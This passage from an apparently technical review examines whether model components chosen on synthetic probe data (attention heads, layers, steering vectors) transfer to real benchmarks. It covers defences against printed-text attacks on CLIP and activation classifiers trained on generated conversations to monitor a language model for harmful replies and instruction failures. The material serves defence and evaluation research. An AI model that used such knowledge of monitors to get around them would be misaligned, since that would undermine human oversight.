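In both studies, the probe sets are real photographs with synthetic words added. The probe and test sets therefore have the same kinds of objects, lighting and clutter, and the same task, and differ mainly in the lettering. Hufe and colleagues printed their words in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, whereas the test images have handwriting on a piece of paper. The results show that components which respond to print also respond to handwriting. They provide very little evidence about whether a head found on coloured shapes over a plain background would work on photographs.

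Even this small synthetic step can mislead a selection method. Hufe and colleagues tried two ways of telling ImageNet-100 photographs with printed words from the originals. A trained linear classifier separated them perfectly. The attention of the head they ranked highest in ViT-B did less well, scoring a random photograph with printed words above a random original 88.7% of the time.

But some of the originals already contained text, such as watermarks and copyright tags. The head's attention to the image rose for these too, so some of its apparent mistakes were correct detections. The classifier labelled many of these originals as free of text, because it had learned to recognise the way the program added words, which doesn't help with real lettering. Yet the classifier separated the synthetic images best, so a team choosing on that basis would have picked it.

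Hufe and colleagues also defended a model that classifies skin lesions. They computed the attention scores as before, but used photographs of lesions with and without printed words to choose which heads to ablate. Under attack, accuracy on one melanoma dataset rose from 62.1% to 81.4%. The test images also had printed words, so this shows that the method works in another field, but not that it works on real lettering.

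### From drawn shapes to COCO photographs

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, made a much larger jump from generated images to photographs. They studied whether a vision-language model marks the object that a question is about, using probe images that contained only a few coloured shapes, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross.

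They gave the model the same drawing with two questions, for instance one about red shapes and one about blue shapes. A red heart in the drawing is relevant only to the first question. They recorded the activity at the image tokens that cover the heart under each question, took the difference, and averaged such differences over many drawings. The resulting steering vector should represent "this object is relevant", whatever the object is.

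If that is right, adding the vector to an irrelevant object should make the model treat it as relevant. For example, if a drawing contains one green shape and a blue cross, adding the vector to the cross should make the model answer "2" when asked how many green shapes there are. For questions about position, Song and colleagues added the vector to one object and subtracted it from another to make the model name the wrong one. They tested this on 1,000 new drawings per task that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly before steering. Steering changed the answer as intended for about 60% of the counting questions and nearly all of the others.

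When applied to 100 COCO photographs, the vectors from the drawings also changed the answers to questions such as "Name all objects to the left of the bottle," and did so far more often than random vectors of the same length. Vectors from the same type of question worked best. Of the transfer results in this section, this one has the widest gap between the probe set and the test images.

However, the photographs were unusually tidy. Song and colleagues accepted only images with at most four objects, all of different kinds, with three clearly separated on the left, in the middle and on the right. They then removed cluttered scenes by hand. The remaining photographs resemble the drawings in composition, if not in appearance. The method also requires matching image tokens to objects, and they used COCO's object outlines to do this.

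It is also unclear how much of the intervention came from the drawings alone. Steering needs a direction, a strength and a range of layers, and Song and colleagues appear to have tuned the strength and layer range on photographs as well as drawings. Only the direction therefore transferred from drawings to photographs, and a team that also had to choose the strength using drawings might see a smaller effect.

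A strong enough random vector can turn "yes" into "no", or a count of one into zero, by damaging the model's representation of the object. Song and colleagues guarded against this, in a way worth copying, by finding the strength at which random vectors began to change answers and keeping all their steering below it.

A component can also transfer to one task but not another. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) examines how vision-language models compare two images, and scores heads on synthetic items by their attention from one image to the matching region of the other. Blocking attention between the images in the top 32 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on new synthetic items by 15.2 points, more than blocking it in almost all random sets of heads from the same layers. On another test set, it changed accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The paper's explanation is that the model's semantic answers do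 not depend on these heads. The weak transfer may therefore be due to the task rather than the images.

### A layer cutoff that moved by 20 layers

Osaka and colleagues ran the same interventions on drawn scenes and photographs and compared the curves. Their experiments are a replication, and they did not choose anything on one kind of image and then apply it to the other.

One experiment stopped the question tokens from attending to the image from a certain layer onward, and varied that layer. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, has 64 layers and answered without reasoning first. On both drawn scenes and photographs, a late cutoff did no harm, but an early one reduced accuracy because the question tokens had not yet received the image information needed to answer. Accuracy fell for cutoffs below about layer 44 on drawn scenes with six or seven shapes, but only below about layer 24 on photographs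 from TallyQA, a counting benchmark.

Suppose a team wants to save computation by skipping attention from the question tokens to the image in the later layers. If it tunes the cutoff on drawings, it will choose layer 44 and skip 20 layers. This does no harm on photographs, but the team could have skipped 40 layers there. If it tunes on photographs instead, it will choose layer 24 and lose accuracy on drawings, where the model still needs this attention somewhere between layers 24 and 43. The cutoff tuned on drawings is safe for photographs here only because the model happens to need the image until a later layer on drawings.

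The same error does more harm to a team that wants to improve the model. On the drawings, layers 24 to 43 look like a promising place to strengthen attention to the image. On photographs, removing the question tokens' access to the image in all of those layers has no visible effect on accuracy, so searching there would probably be wasted effort.

The obvious explanation is that drawings and photographs need different processing, but the two experiments differed in much else:

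| | Drawn scenes | TallyQA photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many objects of one colour | How many objects of one kind |
| Answer | One of five lettered options | A number |
| Image tokens | Up to 256 | Up to 1,280 |
| Image appears | With the question | In an earlier turn |

Any of these could have moved the cutoff, and the last is a plausible cause. When the image comes in an earlier turn, the model processes some text between the image and the question. Osaka and colleagues didn't block that text's access to the image, so the question tokens may have picked up information about the image from it. The experiment therefore can't show that the type of image moved the cutoff, but it does show that the exact layer number may change with the probe set even when the general pattern holds.

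The timing also differed between the drawn scenes and TallyQA when the model reasoned before answering. Osaka and colleagues let the model write some tokens, then blocked its access to the image in every layer. On the drawn scenes, blocking after 32 tokens still did about two thirds as much damage as blocking near the start, and the damage became small only after 64 tokens. On TallyQA, the damage was already small after 32 tokens.

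Results on a third dataset suggest that such differences depend a lot on the task. GQA also consists of photographs, and Osaka and colleagues used questions from it that ask for the colour of an object. As long as the question tokens could attend to the image, blocking access to it during the answer reduced accuracy only slightly on GQA, even from the first token. The same kind of blocking did reduce accuracy on TallyQA. In this respect, counting on photographs was more like counting on drawings than like naming colours on photographs.

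### The same test on photographs and drawings

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, also ran the same tests on generated images and photographs. They fixed the components to compare in advance rather than searching for them, so this too is replication.

In the models Du and colleagues studied, image features enter the language model at its input (the main entry) and again at several deeper layers (the later entries). All of these entries normally carry the same image. Du and colleagues recoloured one object from red to blue, gave the edited image to only some of the entries, and asked the model for the object's colour. The answer indicates which entry the model follows.

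On photographs, the original DeepStack model responded mainly to edits to the later entries. Editing only those entries changed 80 of 128 answers to blue, while editing only the main entry changed 6. In Qwen3-VL-32B, editing only the main entry changed 93 of 126 answers, and editing only the later entries changed none. Drawings of two coloured shapes also showed a stronger effect from the later entries in DeepStack and from the main entry in the Qwen models, so a team that had used only drawings would have reached the right conclusion about each of these models.

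Finer comparisons did not hold up as well. Du and colleagues reduced the contrast of the image at the main entry and measured whether the later entries gained influence. The table gives the change in how strongly an edit at the later entries pushes the model towards "blue" for the edited object, relative to an unedited one, in log odds:

| Model | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.72 | +0.18 |
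| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.83 | +0.49 |
| Granite Vision | +1.10 | −0.08 |
| DeepStack | +0.68 | +0.06 |

Reducing the contrast of drawings clearly increased the influence of the later entries in all four models. With the same reduction on photographs, the increase was six to nine times smaller in the Qwen models and indistinguishable from zero in DeepStack, and in Granite the later entries lost a little influence. The finding from drawings that Granite relies more on its later entries when the picture is faint therefore does not hold for these photographs.

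Results on drawings and photographs also differed when Du and colleagues controlled for the size of the edit. An edit might have more effect at the main entry because it changes the features there more, so they rescaled the change at the main entry to match the change at the later ones. This removed the main entry's advantage in the Qwen models on coloured drawings, but the advantage remained on photographs. However, they had edited all the image tokens for drawings and only those around the object for photographs, and they caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image type.

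The last set of tests agreed better across image types, provided the tasks were similar. These tests degraded the image at every entry and then restored it at the later ones only. On drawings of striped shapes, blurring lowered both Qwen models' accuracy by 50 points. Restoring the later entries recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. On GQA questions about object attributes, the 32B model again recovered more, 22 points compared with 7 for the 8B model.

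For reading, by contrast, restoring the later entries recovered little or nothing in either Qwen model when the drawn images contained short words. The same happened on the scanned documents in DocVQA, where the Qwen models lost 46 to 52 points and recovered at most 3. Granite recovered much of its loss on both the drawn words and DocVQA. Results on drawn words therefore predicted results on real documents well, though drawn stripes would have been a bad guide for the 32B model.

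### The missing comparison

The transfer results show that components chosen on synthetic data can help on real images. They don't show how much better a search on real images would have done, because none of these studies chose components for the same benchmark both on generated questions in its format and on held-out real questions.

This would be convenient to test on the CLIP defences. A team could split the 1,000 images in RTA-100 in half and run the search from *Dyslexify* on one half, with handwritten notes in place of printed words, then test the resulting heads and the original ones on the other half. The difference in accuracy would estimate the loss from choosing heads with synthetic words. If the two sets of heads led to different outcomes on a tenth of the 500 test images, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 points, so the test could detect a loss of three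 points or more.

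## Selection on real questions and on unrelated tasks

Without a head-to-head comparison, we have to judge synthetic selection against results from separate studies in which teams chose components using other data. Some teams used a few questions from the benchmark itself, and some used thousands. Others used a different real dataset or tasks with no apparent connection to the benchmark.

### Ten to twenty questions from the benchmark

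*Do All Individual Layers Help?* introduces TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout), a search that needs only 10, 15 or 20 questions from one category of a benchmark, such as maths or maps. It looks for a layer whose attention block the model is better off without. To test a layer, it sets the weights of the attention block to zero and leaves the feed-forward block alone. (Doing the same to feed-forward blocks produced no real gains, and in the first or last layers it ruined the model.) The procedure is:

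1. Measure the unmodified model's accuracy on the probe set. If it answers every question correctly, draw a new set, because no layer could improve on that.
2. Remove the attention block of each layer in turn, restoring it before moving on, and measure accuracy again.
3. If a single layer gives the largest gain, choose it.
4. If several layers tie, or none helps, add half as many questions again and repeat the search. If that doesn't settle it, add a quarter of the original number.
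5. If layers are still tied, choose the one closest to the output.
6. Remove the chosen attention block and test the model on questions from the same category, taken from a separate pool.

Ties are likely with so few questions, because accuracy on ten questions moves in steps of 10 points and interventions on several of LLaVA's 32 layers may each correct one wrong answer. The extra rounds help somewhat, since a search that starts with 10 questions can end up using about 17, and one that starts with 20 can use 35. The final rule is arbitrary but probably safe, because pruning studies have found that models can often do without their later layers. TaLo also keeps the original model if no layer stands out significantly, but the paper gives no threshold for this.

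They report results for ten categories from five benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the test questions, in percentage points, for each size of probe set:

| Model | 10 questions | 15 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next (8B) | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |

A larger model, InternVL2-26B, gained 3.16 points with 10 questions and 2.43 with 15, on a different list of eight categories.

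The separate test pool is essential here because, by the earlier calculation, the best of 32 useless layers would appear to gain about 21 points on a probe set of 20 questions, and even more on 10. The averages in the table avoid this selection effect, but they are still noisy. The evidence is fairly good for LLaVA, which improved in all ten categories with both 10 and 15 questions. With 15 questions, Qwen2-VL got worse in five of the ten categories. Its accuracy on Maps rose by 16.6 points, the largest gain for either model in these categories, and without Maps its average change would be about −0.3 points.

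The Maps scores are consistent with a test set of about 42 questions, so a gain of 16.6 points is seven more right answers. The gain on Maps was 2.4 points with 10 questions in the probe set and zero with 20. The unmodified model scored 28.6% on Maps in the first two settings and 16.7% in the third, a difference of about five answers. Both models had their lowest average gain with 20 questions, even though a larger probe set should lead to better choices. This also suggests that noise explains much of the variation.

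The choice of categories is a bigger problem. When the team tested every layer across whole benchmarks, they found categories in which removing any layer lowered accuracy, so they concentrated on categories where the model does poorly. This is reasonable for a proof of concept, which is how they describe TaLo, but the averages overstate what others could expect in a category not picked this way.

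MMStar, one of the five benchmarks, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The main results include two of its six categories, maths and instance reasoning, and these were the two in which LLaVA gained the most in a separate comparison of all six. The average gain over all six was only 0.32 points with 10 questions, because losses of 2.9 points on coarse perception and 3.8 on logical reasoning nearly cancelled the gains. A similar comparison on five MMBench categories gave an average gain of 0.94 points.

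The team also checked whether the choice of layer depends on which questions are in the probe set. They drew 50 resampled probe sets for each size and recorded which layer performed best on each. The best layers fell within a narrow range, which differed between the two tasks. Chance alone would probably have produced more scattered results. But the two tasks were again maths and instance reasoning, so the check covers only the categories where TaLo worked best.

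A team with 20 labelled questions could also train the model on them. In the same two categories, the TaLo paper compares its method with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. Averaged over the three sizes of probe set, LLaVA's accuracy on maths was 30.5% unmodified, 32.2% with LoRA and 33.3% with TaLo. On instance reasoning, the corresponding figures were 54.0%, 55.6% and 58.3%. With so few questions, choosing one of 32 layers may be safer than adjusting many weights.

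### Hundreds or thousands of benchmark questions

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, used far more data to look for attention heads that language models do better without. Their probe set, or discovery set, shares no questions with the test set. The search has two stages:

- **Single heads.** They ablate every head on its own and rank the heads by how much accuracy rises on the discovery set. If two heads tie, the one whose removal spoils fewer right answers ranks higher. They keep the top ten.
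- **Combinations.** They ablate all 45 pairs and 120 trios that can be formed from these ten heads. Of these combinations and the ten single heads, they keep the one with the best result.

They then fix the choice and run the test set. The table gives the gains in accuracy there, in percentage points:

| Task | Discovery questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2,000 | +13.1 | +1.4 | +6.3 |
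| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 2,000 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 2,000 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 374 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +5.2 |

All twelve gains are positive, which makes them much more consistent than TaLo's results. The gains on BoolQ and HellaSwag are small, but those test sets have thousands of questions, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. MBPP has only 500 test problems, so a gain of 1.6 points there is eight more correct programs. That is only slightly more than the standard error, which is 1.4 points if the ablation changes a tenth of the outcomes.

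The main results compare each ablated model only with the intact one. They don't include a matched random control, so we can't tell from them how much the two-stage search contributed. Ablating random heads would probably not add 13 points on arithmetic, but we can be less sure that it wouldn't add 1.3 points.

The discovery and test questions also come from the same source, and sometimes from the same file. For Arithmetic, Nguyen and colleagues took 2,000 discovery questions and 1,000 test questions from one set of 20,000 that a program generated from a few templates. Suppose SmolLM3 can do many of the sums but sometimes opens its answer with a phrase that the scoring rule doesn't accept. Ablating a head that causes this opening would raise accuracy on both sets by about the same amount without improving the model's arithmetic.

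An intervention can also improve accuracy on BoolQ because about 62% of the correct answers are "yes". If a model says "no" too readily, ablating a head that pushes it towards "no" will help on BoolQ, including on new questions, but the gain might shrink or disappear on a dataset with equal numbers of each answer. Using separate questions for selection and testing can't prevent this, because both sets come from BoolQ and share its skew towards "yes". There is no evidence that either effect occurred in these experiments, but only a test on a second dataset could rule it out, and the main experiments don't include one.

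This complicates any comparison with synthetic selection. Real questions from the benchmark may produce a larger gain on it because they lead the search to a better head, or to one that merely suits quirks of the benchmark, such as its balance of answers. The difference matters to a team that wants a better model and not just a higher score. That team may be better off with a generated set that has a different balance of answers, even if the measured gain is smaller.

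Nguyen and colleagues also explain how successful training could produce a head that is worth removing. They train a small attention model on two equally weighted tasks. The inputs *U*, *V* and *W* are each +1 or −1 at random. In task A the model receives *U* and *V* and should output *bV*, so the correct weight on *U* is 0. In task B it receives *U* and *W* and should output *aU* + *cW*. If the model gives *U* the weight *w*, its squared error is *w*² on task A and (*a* − *w*)² on task B. The average error is lowest at *w* = *a*/2, where the error on each task is *a*²/4.

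They prove that ordinary training from small random weights can put this compromise into one head. If that head does nothing else, ablating it sets *w* to zero. The error on task A then falls from *a*²/4 to zero, while the error on task B rises from *a*²/4 to *a*². So the head harmed task A even though it was part of the best solution for the two tasks together. They don't claim that this happened in the three language models. If it did, the gains in the table come with losses on other tasks, and a team that wants its model to stay generally useful would need to measure those losses.

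### Another dataset of photographs

A team can choose components on one real dataset and test them on another to avoid fitting the choice to the quirks of a single source. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) did this in *V-SEAM* for two vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, and also chose attention heads on the target benchmark for comparison. Of the studies in this section, theirs comes closest to comparing selection on synthetic data with selection on the target data, but it uses a second real dataset in place of the synthetic one.

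They chose the heads using 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA about objects, attributes and relations, such as "Is the shirt blue?" To score a head, they replaced its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. The ten "positive" heads are those whose replacement lowered this probability most on questions the model had answered correctly, and the ten "negative" heads are those whose replacement raised it most on questions the model had got wrong.

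They then strengthened the positive heads and weakened the negative ones. Each head got a factor λ between 0 and 1, based on how large its effect was compared with the other heads in its group. They multiplied the output of each positive head by 1 + λ and that of each negative head by 1 − λ. This switched off the most harmful head, doubled the output of the most helpful one, and left the head with the smallest effect in each group unchanged.

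On GQA, this raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5% for LLaVA and from 87.0% to 91.7% for InstructBLIP, while removing ten random heads changed it by less than 0.3 points. These gains include some selection bias, because Wang and colleagues measured them on the same questions they had used to choose the heads. A further experiment suggests that the bias is modest. When they chose LLaVA's heads on a random fifth of the questions and tested on all of them, the average gain was 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 points when they chose the heads on all the questions.

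The outside test was POPE, a benchmark that checks whether models report objects that are not in the picture. It has three subsets of about 3,000 questions each. Wang and colleagues tested heads from GQA against heads they had chosen in the same way on 20% of POPE. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | POPE subset | Unmodified | Heads from POPE | Heads from GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Popular objects | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
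| LLaVA | Adversarial | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA | Random objects | 86.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Popular objects | 84.2 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 83.0 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Random objects | 85.2 | 87.2 | 86.9 |

In LLaVA, the heads chosen on GQA did slightly better than those chosen on POPE on all three subsets. The difference is 0.4 or 0.5 points, or 12 to 15 questions per subset, which is too small to show that GQA is the better probe set. In InstructBLIP, the heads chosen on POPE did better on two of the three subsets. Overall, neither probe set seems better. This supports choosing components on other data, since switching datasets did not measurably reduce performance.

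However, the two datasets were very similar. A typical GQA question about objects is "Is there a dog in this picture?", and a typical POPE question is "Is there a chair in the image?" Both are yes-or-no questions. POPE's photographs come from COCO, as do at least some of GQA's, so the two may share pictures. GQA also supplied up to seven times as many questions for the search. In the earlier bound, the larger sample reduces the sampling error *a*, and the near-identical format keeps the mismatch *b* small.

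Part of the gain may also come from the model answering "yes" more often. Before the intervention, LLaVA answered "yes" for 76.7% of the objects that were present, and afterwards it did so for about 80%. On the popular and adversarial subsets, the accuracy figures imply that it also answered "yes" for slightly more objects that were absent. This change improved accuracy because the unmodified model answered "yes" too rarely, but it would hurt a model that already did so too often.

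A test on COCO-QA changed the format more, with questions that ask for a word or a short phrase, such as the colour of a car, instead of a yes or no. Without any new selection, the heads chosen on GQA raised LLaVA's accuracy by 1.1 to 1.9 points and InstructBLIP's by 1.6 to 3.0 points on questions about colours, objects and locations. These gains were smaller than those on GQA, but a better balance between "yes" and "no" can't explain them. Wang and colleagues did not choose heads on COCO-QA itself, so we don't know how much more accuracy doing so would have gained.

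The same three heads in LLaVA's last layers were among the ten most harmful for all seven types of GQA question, including materials, animals and actions. The helpful heads varied much more with the subject. If this holds elsewhere, a team could look for harmful heads using almost any content, but would need a probe set on the right subject to look for helpful ones.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) offer weaker evidence on the same point in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They took 2,000 questions from nine benchmarks and had GPT-4.1 break each one into simpler steps. After human annotators checked the results, the dataset, CogVision, had 1,409 questions and 5,744 steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as mathematical reasoning or recognising objects.

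For each label, they trained an activation classifier on every head to tell steps with that label from other steps. They then selected the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers. *Inference-Time Intervention* used the same method, which can pick heads that the model doesn't need.

To test the heads outside CogVision, they ablated the object-recognition heads on 200 questions from OK-VQA, which requires general knowledge about photographs, and the mathematical heads on 200 from Clevr-Math, which has computer-rendered scenes. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after:

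| Model | OK-VQA | Clevr-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as a significant drop across all models, but accuracy collapsed in only three of the twelve results and rose in three others. The two Gemma models started with low accuracy on Clevr-Math. This test has no random heads for comparison, although in CogVision itself the selected heads usually mattered much more than random ones.

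They also steered the heads by shifting their activity in the direction that runs from its average on wrong answers to its average on right answers. They tested this on all six models with OK-VQA, MathVista and VisuLogic (a set of visual puzzles). Accuracy rose in 13 of the 18 cases, stayed the same in four and fell in one. The average gain was about one percentage point, and the largest was three points, or six questions out of 200. The most consistent gains were on VisuLogic, where the models scored between 24% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

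Jiang and colleagues built CogVision from nine benchmarks that include Clevr-Math and these three, even though they call these three out of domain. They broke the questions into short steps, so the results show some transfer from those steps to full questions. The results provide little evidence about transfer to a new source, and some of the steps in CogVision may even come from the test questions.

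### Arithmetic, emotions and a leaderboard

The TaLo team have some data relevant to whether a component chosen on one task should help on a different one. For nearly 100 tasks, they recorded how removing each layer's attention block changed accuracy, and then correlated these profiles. Several kinds of mathematical task had similar profiles, so a layer that hinders one of them may well hinder the others. However, these tasks mostly come from MathVista, which can count one question under several headings, so some of the similarity probably comes from shared questions. Another of their clusters groups tasks about magnets and engineering with judging the emotion in an image, which have no obvious skill in common.

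The best-known case of transfer between unrelated tasks comes from a hobby project. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, David Noel Ng (2026) reports that his model RYS-XLarge took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024, ahead of thousands of other entries. Ng made it by repeating seven of the middle layers in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, without changing any weights. He chose which layers to repeat using two small sets of questions, one of hard arithmetic problems and one from EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model understands people's emotions in social situations. The leaderboard's six benchmarks test other tasks.

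Accounts differ on how many of the six improved. On the forum Hacker News, dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, which is Ng's own announcement, reported gains on all of them. The unmodified model's scores, listed on its model card, *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b*, show that the correct number is five:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Unmodified | Seven layers repeated | Change |
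|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | A broad, hard exam | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

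Ng's published percentages look larger because they are relative to the earlier score, so the 3.57-point gain on MuSR becomes 17.72%. MuSR accounts for about half of the rise in the average. The other five benchmarks gained an average of 0.66 points.

The arithmetic and EQ-Bench questions share neither content nor format with most of the leaderboard, so overfitting to the leaderboard can't explain the gain. This shows that a component chosen on one set of tasks can help on a range of unrelated ones. If this were common, there would be less reason to make synthetic questions that closely resemble the benchmark, because a few dozen difficult questions of almost any kind would be enough.

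We can't tell from one success how common such successes are. We know about RYS-XLarge because it ranked first among thousands of entries, and picking the top entry favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of hundreds of heads does. Its rank is also mostly due to the model Ng started from, which already averaged 43.61. Ng reports no leaderboard scores for other middle blocks of the same model, so we can't tell whether the search on arithmetic and emotion questions found a special block or whether many middle blocks would have gained a point. The loss on IFEval shows that a search on two tasks can choose a change that harms abilities neither task measures.

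Ng explains this by proposing that the early layers translate the input into a general internal form, the middle layers do the reasoning, and the late layers translate the result back into words. If so, testing on any demanding task would lead to choosing roughly the same layers. The follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, offers some support from a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. In its middle layers, an English and a Chinese sentence with the same meaning had more similar activity than two sentences in the same language with different meanings. But the comparison used only four sentences, and similar activity doesn't show that running the layers twice will help.

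The follow-up is a more useful test of the search itself. Ng scored thousands of ways of repeating layers on just 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotion scenarios. The best, a mixture of four blocks that made the model 48% longer, had a combined gain of 0.24 (the sum of two gains, each on a scale from 0 to 1). Ng then retested 397 of the most promising versions on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios, and the highest combined gain was 0.13. The winner of the search therefore lost at least 46% of its apparent gain. Some of this loss is selection bias, and some may be due to the new arithmetic set, which had a different mix of problems.

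The larger sets also changed which versions looked best. In the search, no single layer raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, however many times Ng repeated it. On the larger set, one extra pass through layer 33 raised it by 0.095, and repeating eight layers raised it by only 0.101. Either the search's 16 scenarios were too few to detect the effect, or the unmodified model did unusually badly on the larger set's 139. Repeating a few random layers would help show which explanation is right. The result also conflicts with Ng's earlier claim that repeating a single layer does nothing. The follow-up has no results on unrelated benchmarks, so it doesn't add a second case of choosing a version on one set of tasks and testing it on unrelated ones.

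Ng's successful blocks are in the middle of the model, but *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) found that repeating the initial attention layers once or twice often improves performance on a range of language tasks, with or without further training. These results can both be right, because Eyal and colleagues repeated only the attention part of a layer and Ng repeated the whole layer. In *CircuitProbe*'s tests, repetition harmed models with 7 billion parameters or more. This is harder to reconcile with Ng's results, because both of Ng's models are much larger than that.

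Another group has since applied Ng's method to Qwen3.8-27B and tested the result on a different kind of benchmark. According to the model card, *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF*, repeating layers 16–19 raised the score on a small set of reasoning questions by 11.76 points, equivalent to two more right answers in 17. On 1,006 cases from BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, the gain was 0.60 points. Only the modified model was right in 36 cases and only the original in 30, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.539). The modified model did worse at arithmetic and slightly worse on Ng's larger set of emotion scenarios. The group calls the release experimental.

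## How the make-up of synthetic data affects transfer

A team that generates its own questions could write more of them, cover more kinds of question, make them harder or make them look more like the benchmark. Little direct evidence shows which of these helps a search for heads or layers. But researchers have varied the data while keeping the real test fixed in three related tasks: training activation classifiers, pruning models, and explaining what image classifiers respond to.

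### Classifiers trained on generated conversations

Some developers monitor language models with activation classifiers, which they usually train on conversations written by another model. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained such classifiers on the activity of one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect three concepts:

- **High-stakes situations.** The four evaluation sets are chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues and requests to an AI agent with tools.
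- **Harmful replies.** The four sets include everyday dilemmas with good or bad advice, and dangerous requests that the assistant either refuses or fulfils.
- **Following instructions.** Each of the six sets has its own type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or contradicting a document the user supplied.

The 14 sets have 6,462 conversations. They are real in that they come from existing datasets, though some replies are artificial, such as stock refusals.

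Four language models, among them DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each wrote their own training data. A general prompt gave them only a definition of the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. The table gives AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), averaged over the four generators:

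| Concept | Trained on real data | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed prompt, 590 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the first column, Checkervarty trained and tested the classifier on different parts of the same evaluation set. All three concepts score about 0.98, so the classifier can detect them equally well and the lower scores come from the synthetic data. With the detailed prompt and 590 samples, the remaining gaps are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14. A team with no real data might do slightly worse, because Checkervarty used real labelled conversations to decide when to stop training.

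The instruction classifier may need so many more samples because each kind of instruction failure is difficult to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the others. To separate these explanations, Checkervarty treated each evaluation set as one kind of conversation and trained three classifiers for it: one on generated samples of that kind, one on samples of every kind, and one on samples of every kind except that one. Difficulty is the number of samples of a set's own kind that a classifier needs to reach half of the total improvement on that set. Coverage is how much samples of the other kinds help.

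| Concept | Samples for half the gain, own kind only | Samples for half the gain, all kinds mixed | Share of the gain without the own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction | 11 | 117 | 67% |

The kinds are about equally easy to learn. With mixed data, the instruction classifier needs about ten times as many samples as the other two classifiers, but with data of the right kind it needs only 1.6 times as many. Poor coverage accounts for the remaining factor of six, which is 79% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. With real conversations instead of generated ones, it accounts for 66%. For example, a classifier trained only on real unjustified refusals was close to chance on every other instruction set; recognising refusals doesn't help it detect answers that contradict a document.

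Coverage determines how much data a classifier needs, but not the highest score it can reach. When Checkervarty used only samples of the right kind, the score reached 0.99 or above with real samples but levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 with generated ones. More samples would not close this gap, just as more drawings from the same program don't reduce the mismatch *b*. Better prompts raised the score by up to 0.23 on one set, but the model that wrote them had read the evaluation files.

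Using several generators also does not replace the need to cover several kinds of data. Pooling small sets from all four generators improved the high-stakes classifier, made little difference to the harmfulness classifier, and gave worse results than Llama's data alone on four of the six instruction sets.

Checkervarty suggests a way to estimate the data needed from generated samples alone. Train a classifier on one kind, test it on the others, and call the typical AUROC *T*. With *K* kinds, the mixed set needs roughly

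*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many samples as a single kind. If the kinds cover each other perfectly, *T* is 1 and so is *R*. If they don't help each other at all, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*. The estimate is rough. For instruction it gives 3.0, and the measured median was 6.3.

Checkervarty read concepts from the model's activity at a layer fixed in advance and never altered the model, so the study didn't test how to choose a component to change. A good classifier score doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the same is true when researchers rank heads by classifier accuracy. The results show how well one kind of data stands in for another, but a head that affects one kind of question might affect the others more or less than the classifier scores suggest.

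### Text that decides which weights to delete

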